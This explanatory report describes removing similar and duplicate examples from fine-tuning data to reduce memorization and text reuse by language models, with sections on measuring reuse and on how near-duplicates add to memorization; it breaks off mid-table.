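# Removing similar examples from fine-tuning data to reduce text reuse by language models

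## Fine-tuning, text reuse and similar training examples

Removing similar examples from fine-tuning data is a proposed way to make language models repeat less of their training text. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such programs. Developers usually train a model first on an enormous general collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it again on a small, specialised one. Afterwards the model may copy passages from the small collection exactly, reword them or condense them, all of which is called text reuse. Small collections often contain groups of very similar texts, and the proposal is to delete most of each group before fine-tuning.

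### Tokens, pre-training and fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text: whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, in the notation of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) roughly:

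P(x₀, …, xₙ) = P(x₀) · P(x₁ | x₀) · … · P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that real text gets a higher probability. At each position, the training program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better prediction. If a model gives every actual token in a text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity on that text is 4.

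The training objective does not distinguish between learning how English works and retaining one particular paragraph, since both lower the loss. Retaining a specific training sequence is called memorization. Researchers detect it when the model reproduces the sequence or gives it an unusually high probability.

Pre-training is the first and by far the larger round of training. Dolma, a corpus published in full, holds three trillion tokens, and Barolo reports that 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective on far less data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) states that supervised fine-tuning "is no different from pre-training" apart from its smaller, higher-quality dataset.

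People fine-tune for two main reasons. Domain adaptation makes a model better at a kind of text, such as biomedical abstracts. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests in general. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, studied both with at most 5,000 examples per dataset, to resemble the small private collections typical in practice. They trained for up to eight epochs (complete passes over the data). Verbatim memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the model reached its best score on text held back from training. Stopping when that score peaks, as is usual, may therefore be too late to prevent memorization.

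Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) point out in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* that practitioners fine-tune far more often than they pre-train and usually control the whole dataset. Because fine-tuning is also small in scale, they can inspect the data and remove examples before training begins.

### How a model's output is sampled

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Most applications instead reshape the probabilities in one or more ways and then draw a token at random. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines these ways of reshaping.

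Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number t before converting them into probabilities, so that token i gets exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t), where u is the raw score. At t = 1 nothing changes, and below 1 the likely tokens gain at the expense of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Here is an invented case with four possible words after "The patient received":

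| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| antibiotics | 0.300 | 0.247 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| fluids | 0.150 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.158 |
| applause | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p and top-k sampling cut off the tail because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words like "applause". Each is improbable, but their combined probability is high enough that unrestricted sampling repeatedly picks one, and Holtzman and colleagues found that this made the text incoherent. They preferred top-p to top-k because the number of sensible next words varies greatly with context, while k stays fixed.

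Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), who proposed the remedy in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, suspect that the cut-off pushes a model towards memorized tokens, because discarding the less probable tokens leaves fewer alternatives that would lead it away from memorized text.

### Kinds of reuse and kinds of duplicate

Suppose a fine-tuning corpus contains this passage: "Keep the vaccine between 2 and 8 degrees. Freezing ruins it, so leave a gap between the vials and the cooling plate. Throw away any vial that has frozen."

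Verbatim reuse is exact copying, as when the model's output repeats the sentence "Freezing ruins it, so leave a gap between the vials and the cooling plate." Paraphrase reuse keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes its words or their order, as in "Leave space between the cooling plate and the vials, because frost spoils the vaccine." Idea reuse repeats the core content at a different length. For example, "The vaccine has to stay cold without ever freezing" condenses three sentences into one. Expanding one sentence into a paragraph would also count.

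The three categories come from research on plagiarism, and Jooyoung Lee and colleagues use the word "plagiarism" throughout. They treat every instance as a problem because they worked with academic and legal writing, where originality matters, but they leave open whether repeating training text can ever be desirable. "Text reuse" is a more neutral term, which suits the debatable cases among their examples. In one, which they class as paraphrase, a generated sentence describes natural killer cells as a first line of immune defence. The matching training sentence makes the same point, but many immunology textbooks would too.

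Duplication occurs between two training texts, whereas reuse occurs between a model's output and a training text. Take the sentence "The clinic closes at five on Fridays." An exact duplicate is the same sentence again. A near-duplicate shares most of the wording but differs in some tokens, as in "The clinic closes at six on Fridays." A semantic duplicate says the same thing in largely different words, as in "On Friday the surgery shuts its doors at 5 pm." The near-duplicate contradicts the original while the semantic duplicate agrees with it, so similar wording does not reliably indicate similar meaning.

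Web text contains many near-duplicates that share a template and differ only in the details filled in. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, show two airline advertisements that are identical except for the countries, months, airports and number of weekly flights. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, give an example of semantic duplicates, "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel". Terminology varies between papers. Lingo and Chhajer call that pair near-duplicates, and some papers call near-duplicates fuzzy duplicates.

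Deduplication means deleting all but one, or all but a few, of a group of duplicates of any of these kinds.

### Where similar examples come from

A specialised corpus tends to be repetitive because its texts come from the same institutions and follow the same forms. Scientific articles carry publishers' notices, and Jooyoung Lee and colleagues found part of one licence statement from the medical publisher BMJ 588 times in Cord-19, a collection of papers about COVID-19. Patent claims follow legal formulas, and many begin with a phrase like "The method of claim 1, further comprising". Shared formulas do not necessarily make whole documents similar, though. On Lee and colleagues' measure of average similarity between documents, Cord-19 scored more than twice as high as their patent corpus.

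Email contains even more repeated text. The standard research collection holds 517,401 messages from 150 mailboxes at Enron, the energy company. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed 289,303 of them, or 56%, because they shared nearly all their wording with another message. It removed a further 35,339 because the whole message also appeared inside another one, as happens when people reply and forward. Some repetition comes from subscriptions, such as a weather service that sends the same email every day with a new forecast, and some from mail software that automatically adds advertisements and legal disclaimers. *This Email Could Save Your Life* (2019), a study of subject lines, had to remove these additions before using the messages.

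This repetition seems to increase memorization. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model, Pythia-1.4B, on a million short sequences from each of six sources and tested how many it could complete word for word. It completed 0.015% of the sequences from general web text, 4.1% from chatbot conversations and 4.6% from Enron email. The sources differ in more than repetitiveness, so these rates alone are weak evidence that repetition matters. But for the conversations, a classifier using only duplicate counts and each text's compressibility distinguished memorized sequences from the rest with a score of about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that duplicated and templated text largely drives memorization in email and chat.

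Synthetic data, which a model writes to train another model or itself, is another source of similar examples. In the influential *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks by hand, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing pool and asked it for new ones until they had 52,445. To keep the collection varied, they added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. *SeRL* (2025), which trains models on instructions they generate themselves, still used the same threshold.

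Such a filter compares wording, so "intelligent hydration vessel" would pass it even with "smart water bottle" already in the pool. Without any filter, models often repeat themselves. Lingo and Chhajer asked a model for five exam questions 200 separate times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were close in meaning to a question from the first 50 batches. The figure was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the topic makes a large difference. Models repeat themselves because each request starts from a blank context, and nothing steers the model away from its earlier answers. Generating from real material helps. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), conversations that a model rewrote from real posts were much more diverse than conversations it composed from scratch.

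### Who is harmed by reuse

Authors have the most visible complaint, because models can reproduce their work without credit or payment. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes openly available models that reproduce the first pages of the Harry Potter books. It also reviews several lawsuits, including one in which the New York Times alleged that ChatGPT could repeat substantial passages of its articles on request.

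Text reuse can also harm people whose names and details appear in training data. Jooyoung Lee and colleagues collected 1,193 reused sequences from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, without fine-tuning it. Nearly 28% contained a person's full name and some information about a location. Email addresses and phone numbers also appeared, in reworded and condensed text as well as in exact copies, so a filter that blocks only verbatim copying would miss some of this information. No credit card or social security numbers appeared, and everything exposed was already public on the web.

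That last point is less reassuring for fine-tuning, where the data may be customer messages or internal documents that were never public. A leak then harms the organisation that owns the data as well as the people in it. Xiong and colleagues mention health care and customer service as fields in which a leak would also cause trouble under privacy law. Some companies avoid the risk by not fine-tuning. Ryan and colleagues say that retrieval-augmented generation is popular partly because fine-tuning on private text risks leaking it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt.

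### Where the proposal came from

Deduplication was already used in pre-training. In 2021 Katherine Lee and colleagues, most of them at Google, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web corpus, and reported that models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorized text about a tenth as often. Kandpal and colleagues studied duplication and privacy in 2022, and Xiong and colleagues summarise both papers. In 2023 Jooyoung Lee and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuning and to reuse beyond exact copying. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on scholarly and legal texts, compared versions with and without the most similar documents, and suggested that restricting similarity could become "a simple solution" to reuse. They meant similarity within the fine-tuning corpus and also between that corpus and the pre-training data; this report is about the first. The proposal was a modest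 part of the paper, and they acknowledged that it did not eliminate reuse. *Beyond memorization*, Penn State's own article about the study, does not mention it.

Removing similar examples from fine-tuning data works as a remedy only if four claims are true. First, similar examples must increase reuse, rather than just appear in corpora that models reuse for other reasons. Second, practitioners must be able to find these examples, including those that share a meaning but almost no wording. Third, deleting them must reduce reuse, which isn't guaranteed because at least one copy of each text stays in the data. Fourth, the model must still perform well on the task it was fine-tuned for.

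## How reuse of training text is measured

Researchers measure reuse in four main ways. Some require the model to write out the training text, while others need only the probabilities it assigns to that text, so the same model can show little reuse on one measure and much more on another.

### Prefix completion

The most common test gives the model the beginning of a training sequence and checks whether it writes the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) formally defined a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when given p under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the number is extractable when it is the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is". Researchers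 usually supply 50 tokens and require the next 50 to match exactly. In Carlini and colleagues' data, 50 tokens were about 25 words, or 127 characters.

A model can reproduce training text without having memorized it, because some text is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on text from their training set, then tested GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, on the same text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The sample deliberately included a lot of duplicated text, so neither figure describes ordinary training data. The Stanford AI Lab describes an apparent case of memorization from a single exposure, in which Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its training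 data. However, a version of the model saved before training reached that list also completed it.

Short matches are especially unreliable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. For 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the estimated rate for comparable unseen passages was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Fine-tuning allows a simpler control because researchers can test the base model first. Borkar and colleagues excluded every sequence the base model could already complete.

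The test also misses memorized text. One reason is that the prefix may be too short. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Another reason is that greedy decoding yields only one continuation. In an example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* differs slightly from the book, so the test records a failure. But under top-k sampling, the model produces the exact passage with a probability of 0.143, or about once in seven attempts. Researchers can calculate this probability without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token of the passage.

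Such probabilities can reveal memorization that no user would encounter. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author as a baseline. Only 12.3% of the book was nearly certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

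### Searching unprompted output

Most users do not have the training text to use as a prompt, so a second approach is to let the model write freely and then search the training corpus for what it wrote. Jooyoung Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 by prompting GPT-2 with only the marker that separates documents. They collected 10,000 documents for each combination of model and decoding method and reported the percentage that contained reuse.

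The result depends on the decoding settings and omits text that the model could have reproduced but didn't. According to Carlini and colleagues, an earlier study of this kind identified only about 600 memorized examples from GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training data. Using prefixes, they estimated that the larger GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training set. The percentages are also noisy when reuse is rare. A rate of 0.5% among 10,000 documents is 50 documents, and repeating the experiment could easily give 40 or 60.

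Searching the whole corpus can catch reuse that prefix completion misses, such as when a model begins with one training text and continues with a passage from another. Carlini and colleagues found considerably more memorization when they accepted a match anywhere in the training set, but the search took too much computation to use in all their experiments.

### Looser matching

Exact matching misses a copied passage if the model changes a single comma. Edit distance allows for such changes by counting them. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Suppose a model inserts "always" after "clinic" in "The clinic closes at five on Fridays". The Levenshtein distance, counted in words, is 1. The Hamming distance over the first seven words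 is 5, because every word after the insertion has shifted by one position.

Other measures count shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. BLEU, a machine translation score, is based on the share of the output's runs of one to four words that also occur in the reference text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) counted a continuation as approximately memorized if its BLEU score exceeded 0.75, and found up to twice as many cases as with exact matching. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and warned that it might both overcount and undercount. According to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), Katherine Lee and colleagues, in their 2021 work on deduplication, counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a 50-token string from the training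 data. This rule requires exact copying, but it counts a copied passage even when the rest of the text is new.

Researchers can also measure the probability that a model produces an exact or near match. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text has a probability of 0.143, while three slightly different continuations, including the exact text, have a combined probability of 0.358. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages they tested were extractable from OLMo 2 32B in nearly exact form and 1.42% exactly.

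All these scores compare wording, so they give little credit to a semantic duplicate.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data without having the model write anything. The researcher computes the model's loss on the text and predicts that it was in the training data if the loss is unusually low. Simple text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so better versions correct for difficulty. Xiong and colleagues describe methods that subtract a second model's loss, divide by the text's compressed size, or look only at the tokens that the model predicted worst. The strongest methods train many comparison models on different subsets of the data, which takes a lot of compute.

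The usual summary of accuracy is the ROC AUC. Each possible threshold gives a true positive rate, the share of training texts correctly flagged, and a false positive rate, the share of unseen texts wrongly flagged. The ROC curve plots the first against the second, and the AUC is the area under it. It equals the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. If three training texts score 9, 7 and 4 and three unseen texts score 8, 3 and 2, the training text has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. (The score of about 0.95 that Borkar and colleagues obtained for chatbot conversations is also an AUC, but it measures how well they predicted which texts would pass the prefix test.)

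A high AUC means that training texts and unseen texts are easy to tell apart, and a small difference in loss can be enough for that. Suppose that after fine-tuning the average loss is 2.8 per token on every training text and 3.0 on every comparable unseen text. The AUC is then a perfect 1, but the probability of generating a particular 50-token passage from the training data is only e^(−2.8 × 50), or about 10⁻⁶¹.

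Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) observed this gap in practice in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 to run one of the strongest methods. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical pre-training conditions but reached 0.797 for a model trained for ten epochs, which is closer to how people fine-tune. For a model trained for one epoch, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the method ranked highest were training texts. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing one exact copy.

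Near-duplicates cause a further problem, because a text can be absent from the training data while a version with one changed word is present. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore treat near-duplicates of training texts as training texts. The problem particularly affects deduplication experiments, because a near-duplicate of a deleted text often remains in the data.

### One output, four results

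Consider again the storage instructions from the previous section: "Keep the vaccine between 2 and 8 degrees. Freezing ruins it, so leave a gap between the vials and the cooling plate. Throw away any vial that has frozen." A researcher gives a fine-tuned model the first sentence, and it continues: "Frost spoils it, so leave space between the vials and the cooling plate. Discard any vial that has frozen." The four measures could give these results:

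| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix completion | No reuse | The first word already differs |
| Search of unprompted output | No reuse | In 10,000 free samples, the model never wrote about vaccines |
| Edit distance, at most 30% of words | Reuse | Six edits turn the original 21 words into the output |
| Membership inference | In the training data | The loss on the original is far below the loss on similar unseen leaflets |

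Most readers would call this output reuse. A limit of 25% on the edit distance would have reversed that result as well.

### The detection pipeline of the 2023 study

None of these measures identifies idea reuse, so Jooyoung Lee and colleagues built a detector for all three kinds. For each generated document, it first searches the training corpus for the 10 most similar documents. The search uses BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. Retrieving 5 or 30 documents made little difference to the measured rates.

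The second step is text alignment, which finds the matching passages in each pair of documents. The researchers used a method that won a 2014 competition at PAN, a series of plagiarism detection contests. It compares sentences by their weighted word overlap, joins neighbouring matches into longer passages and labels each passage by type of reuse. When the researchers checked 200 results by hand, only 51% of the passages labelled as paraphrases were labelled correctly. Some of the mislabelled passages were copies with one character changed, and others differed from the source in a number or date.

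They therefore added two checks for paraphrases. A version of the language model RoBERTa estimates the probability that two sentences are paraphrases, and a second program extracts named entities, such as people, places and dates. The detector accepts a passage only if at least one pair of sentences scores between 0.5 and 0.998 and the two sentences contain exactly the same named entities. The upper limit excludes near-identical sentences. In the hand-checked sample, these checks raised the precision for paraphrases to 0.88.

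Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. The researchers measured both on two sets of artificial document pairs. The first came from PAN's 2013 contest, whose organisers made paraphrases by swapping synonyms or translating text back and forth, and created examples of idea reuse with summarisation programs. The researchers made the second set from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, using newer translation and summarisation models.

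| Kind of reuse | PAN precision | PAN recall | OpenWebText precision | OpenWebText recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.723 | 0.846 | 0.785 |
| Idea | 1.00 | 0.412 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The near-perfect precision for idea reuse is misleading. The OpenWebText set contains no unrelated pairs, so it cannot show how often text that reuses nothing is wrongly flagged, and precision was only 0.62 in the hand-checked sample. The recall figures may also be too high, since both sets consist of ready-made pairs and so probably do not test whether the search would have found the source.

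For the main experiments, the researchers also set minimum lengths. Verbatim reuse required a shared string of at least 256 characters, and any kind of reuse required at least 150 characters on both sides. The vaccine example would be too short to count. Because of these limits and the low recall, the researchers describe their counts as a lower bound. For idea reuse, this is plausible even with the false positives. If precision was 0.62 and recall was between 0.30 and 0.41, 100 flagged cases would include 62 of roughly 150 to 210 real cases.

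An undercount matters less when comparing models trained on unfiltered and filtered data, provided that the detector misses the same share of cases in both, which it may not. For example, it can miss templated text in which every sentence repeats the training text except for the date. The shared strings may be too short to count as verbatim reuse, and the entity check prevents the passage from counting as a paraphrase because the dates differ. If a change in the training data shifted a model's output towards such text, reuse would appear to fall.

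### Why idea reuse is hardest to measure

Verbatim reuse can be tested objectively, and a paraphrase can be compared with its source sentence by sentence. Neither method works for idea reuse. It differs from paraphrase only in how much it shortens the source, and how much shorter a paraphrase must be to count as a summary, and so as idea reuse, is a matter of judgement.

*PlagBench* (Lee, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to distinguish types of text reuse. The team had three language models produce 46,500 text pairs from scientific abstracts, short stories and technology news, covering paraphrases, summaries and new text on the same topic. Human annotators judged a sample and agreed unanimously on 87% of the labels for new text, 75% for summaries and only 52% for paraphrases. The team discarded the most disputed pairs and gave 810 others to five language models to judge.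 GPT-4 Turbo recognised nearly all the exact copies and 82% to 100% of the paraphrases, depending on which model had written them. It correctly labelled only 16% to 18% of the summaries, and no other judge exceeded 18%. Most of the errors were summaries labelled as paraphrases. When the judges only had to decide whether a text was plagiarised at all, the best two were almost perfect.

*PlagBench* also retested the 2023 detector, which flagged 82% to 89% of the summaries as some form of plagiarism. That is at least twice its recall in the original tests, so the detector's accuracy evidently depends heavily on the texts being checked.

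Even with a clear definition of idea reuse, a match may reflect only widely shared facts, such as the point about natural killer cells that many textbooks also make. Shared genre can also produce matches. In the 2023 study, the detector matched a generated description of a patent for choosing advertisements based on a user's behaviour to a patent claim about choosing them based on a reader's interaction with news items. The two texts share a subject and the conventions of patent writing, and the model may have learned only those.

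Researchers can check whether a model reused an exact passage or matched it by coincidence by testing a model that never saw the passage. This is harder with a widely known fact, because they would have to remove every document that states it. A more practical control is to run the detector on comparable documents from outside the training data and measure how often it reports a match. Jooyoung Lee and colleagues searched only the training corpora, so their counts include an unknown number of coincidences.

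Recent contests have made detection harder by using language models to disguise the source. In 2025, PAN's organisers replaced paragraphs in scientific papers with paraphrases by language models. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) reports that Linq, an embedding model that compares texts by meaning, outperformed every submission. In the 2026 task, language models merged two to four papers into a new one, and contestants had to find the originals among 100,000. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* that Linq placed 44.5% of the sources in its top ten, while BM25 applied to whole documents placed 57.7%. They attribute BM25's success to technical terms that remain after rewording. The winning system searched separately for each sentence and combined BM25 with embeddings, which raised the figure to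 85.4%. The 2023 pipeline begins with a whole-document BM25 search, so it may have missed documents that drew on several sources.

The organisers also had models merge papers without checking that recognisable traces of the originals remained. They left this second collection out of the main ranking because they could not tell whether some of the documents still contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

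## Why similar training examples increase reuse

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and similar texts tend to change them in similar ways. Ten versions of one text can therefore have some of the effect of ten exact copies. The size of this effect depends on whether the versions share their wording or only their meaning.

### How training on one text affects another

At each step, the training program works out how the loss on the current text would change if each parameter rose slightly. The list of these rates, one per parameter, is the text's gradient. The program then moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss on that text. (In practice it averages the gradients of several texts at a time.)

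The same step also changes the loss on every other text. If the program takes a small step of size η on text y, the loss on text x changes by roughly

−η · |g(x)| · |g(y)| · cos(g(x), g(y))

where g is a text's gradient, |g| is the gradient's length, and the cosine compares the directions of the two gradients. If the cosine is 1 and the lengths are equal, training on y helps the model predict x as much as training on x itself would. A cosine of 0 means no effect, and a negative one means that training on y makes x harder to predict.

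An exact copy of "The clinic closes at five on Fridays" has the same gradient as the original, so the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1. If "five" is changed to "six", the model still has to predict the same word at nearly every position, so the gradients should be similar. For the paraphrase "On Friday the surgery shuts its doors at 5 pm", the model has to make quite different predictions, so the gradient will resemble the original's only if the model processes the two sentences in similar ways internally.

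This formula covers a single small training step. Over a full run, the gradients change as the parameters change, and they shrink as the model learns to predict a text well. Researchers therefore can't tell from the cosine alone how much a near-duplicate adds by the end of training, and have to train models to find out.

A small fall in loss can greatly increase verbatim reuse, because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the average loss per token on a 25-token passage falls by 0.28, the passage becomes about 1,100 times as likely (e^(0.28 × 25)).

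### Exact repetition

The early evidence comes from pre-training. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4, a corpus of web pages: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that were in copied 50-token strings. After one epoch, the share was 1.926% for the original corpus, 0.189% without near-duplicate documents and 0.138% without repeated strings. After two epochs, the figures were 1.571%, 0.264% and 0.168%. Copying had increased in both models trained on deduplicated data but remained far below the level of the model trained on the original corpus.

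When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated text, the model trained on the original corpus closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. Models trained on deduplicated data did so much less often, but they still copied more after these prompts than after prompts from texts that had always been unique. Deduplication may have missed some copies, or the texts that people repeat may be easier to predict.

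Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, compared how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data with how often models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generated it. Models generated a sequence that occurred ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The researchers had expected twice as many copies to make a sequence twice as likely, and they did not explain the steeper rise. Part of the reason may be that small increases in each token's probability multiply across the sequence, as in the 25-token example.

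The rise was steeper than proportional for every sequence length, model size and sampling method that Kandpal and colleagues tried. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the expected number of copies in the output, whether a sequence was rare or common in the data. They also found that a model trained on deduplicated data emitted about a twentieth as much training text. For this result they used two of the models that Katherine Lee and colleagues had trained, so it is not an independent replication.

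Both studies relied on duplicates that already existed in web text. A licence notice that occurs 500 times also differs in other ways from a diary entry that occurs once, and some of those differences could make it easier to reproduce. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted book passages, invented biographies, exam questions and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed documents that already contained the inserted texts to keep the counts accurate.

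The table shows how well the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, after training on 500 billion tokens, separated inserted texts from comparable texts the researchers had left out. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Exact copies | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
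| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The training texts and the number of copies of each were chosen at random, so repetition itself must have caused the increase. It takes more copies for a model to reproduce a text than for its loss on that text to fall measurably. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies measurably lowered the loss, but differences in exact generation appeared only at 16 copies.

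A single copy had almost no effect on this model, but repetition should do more harm in fine-tuning, because a fine-tuning corpus is small and comes last. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had a stronger effect when the whole corpus was 100 billion tokens instead of 500 billion. The final model had not memorized texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when the copies were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. The larger model also needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorize a text.

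### Near-duplicates as fractions of a copy

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures how much a near-duplicate contributes to memorization compared with an exact copy. The researchers used Llama 2 7B to generate 200 canaries, which are artificial texts planted in training data to test for memorization. Each canary was 100 tokens long and had a 50% chance of being planted. For each one they planted, the researchers inserted the original and nine altered versions at random places in one of 100 public-domain books, which together contained 8.8 million tokens. They then trained an existing model on the books for one epoch.

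Afterwards they used membership inference on the original canaries and recorded the AUC. They repeated the training with one to ten exact copies of each canary and no altered versions, and found how many exact copies would produce the same AUC, interpolating between whole numbers. If that number is ν, the exact-duplicate equivalent of one altered version is

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 from both the numerator and the denominator because one of the ten planted texts is always the unaltered original. A ρ of 1 means an altered version contributes as much as an exact copy, and a ρ of 0 means it contributes nothing.

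In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, each of the nine versions had 10 of its 100 tokens replaced by other plausible ones. The original and these nine versions had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was (6.36 − 1) / 9, or about 0.60. The average ρ over five runs was 0.65, which means that one original and nine versions have the same effect as 1 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.85 exact copies.

The researchers tested four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters: GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The ranges for replaced tokens cover all four models, and the other results are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

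| How the nine versions differ from the original | ρ | Exact copies that all ten texts amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 10 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 | 8.5 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 | 6.4–6.9 |
| Chunks shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 | 5.8 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 | 2.2–2.7 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 0.13–0.34 | 2.2–4.1 |

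The last column holds for nine versions, the only number Shilov and colleagues used. Applying the formula to a group of 3 or 300 assumes each version adds the same amount.

Inserted text weakened memorization surprisingly little. With ten random tokens between the 20-token chunks, ρ was still 0.70. When the researchers scattered the same chunks separately through the data, so that the model rarely saw two of them together, ρ fell to 0.48. The difference suggests that the model had also learned how the chunks fit together, despite the random tokens between them. Even with a random token between every two tokens of the canary, ρ was 0.21. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction, may learn to give the inserted tokens little weight.

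Changing the order reduced the effect more, but some of it survived extensive shuffling. When the researchers kept runs of ten tokens intact and shuffled them until half of all token pairs had changed order, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the same runs scattered separately. In another test, they deleted 20 evenly spaced tokens so that no version shared more than four consecutive tokens with the original. Each version still counted as 0.38 of an exact copy, although a search for long identical strings would not find any of them.

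The values of ρ were similar for three methods of membership inference and for different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They were also similar for near-duplicates taken from a real web corpus. But ρ measures how detectable a canary becomes, which is not the same as how often the model writes it out. The researchers therefore also gave the models the first 50 tokens of each canary and compared the greedy continuation with the real one:

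| Texts planted for each canary | Mean BLEU, GPT-Neo 1.3B | Mean BLEU, GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
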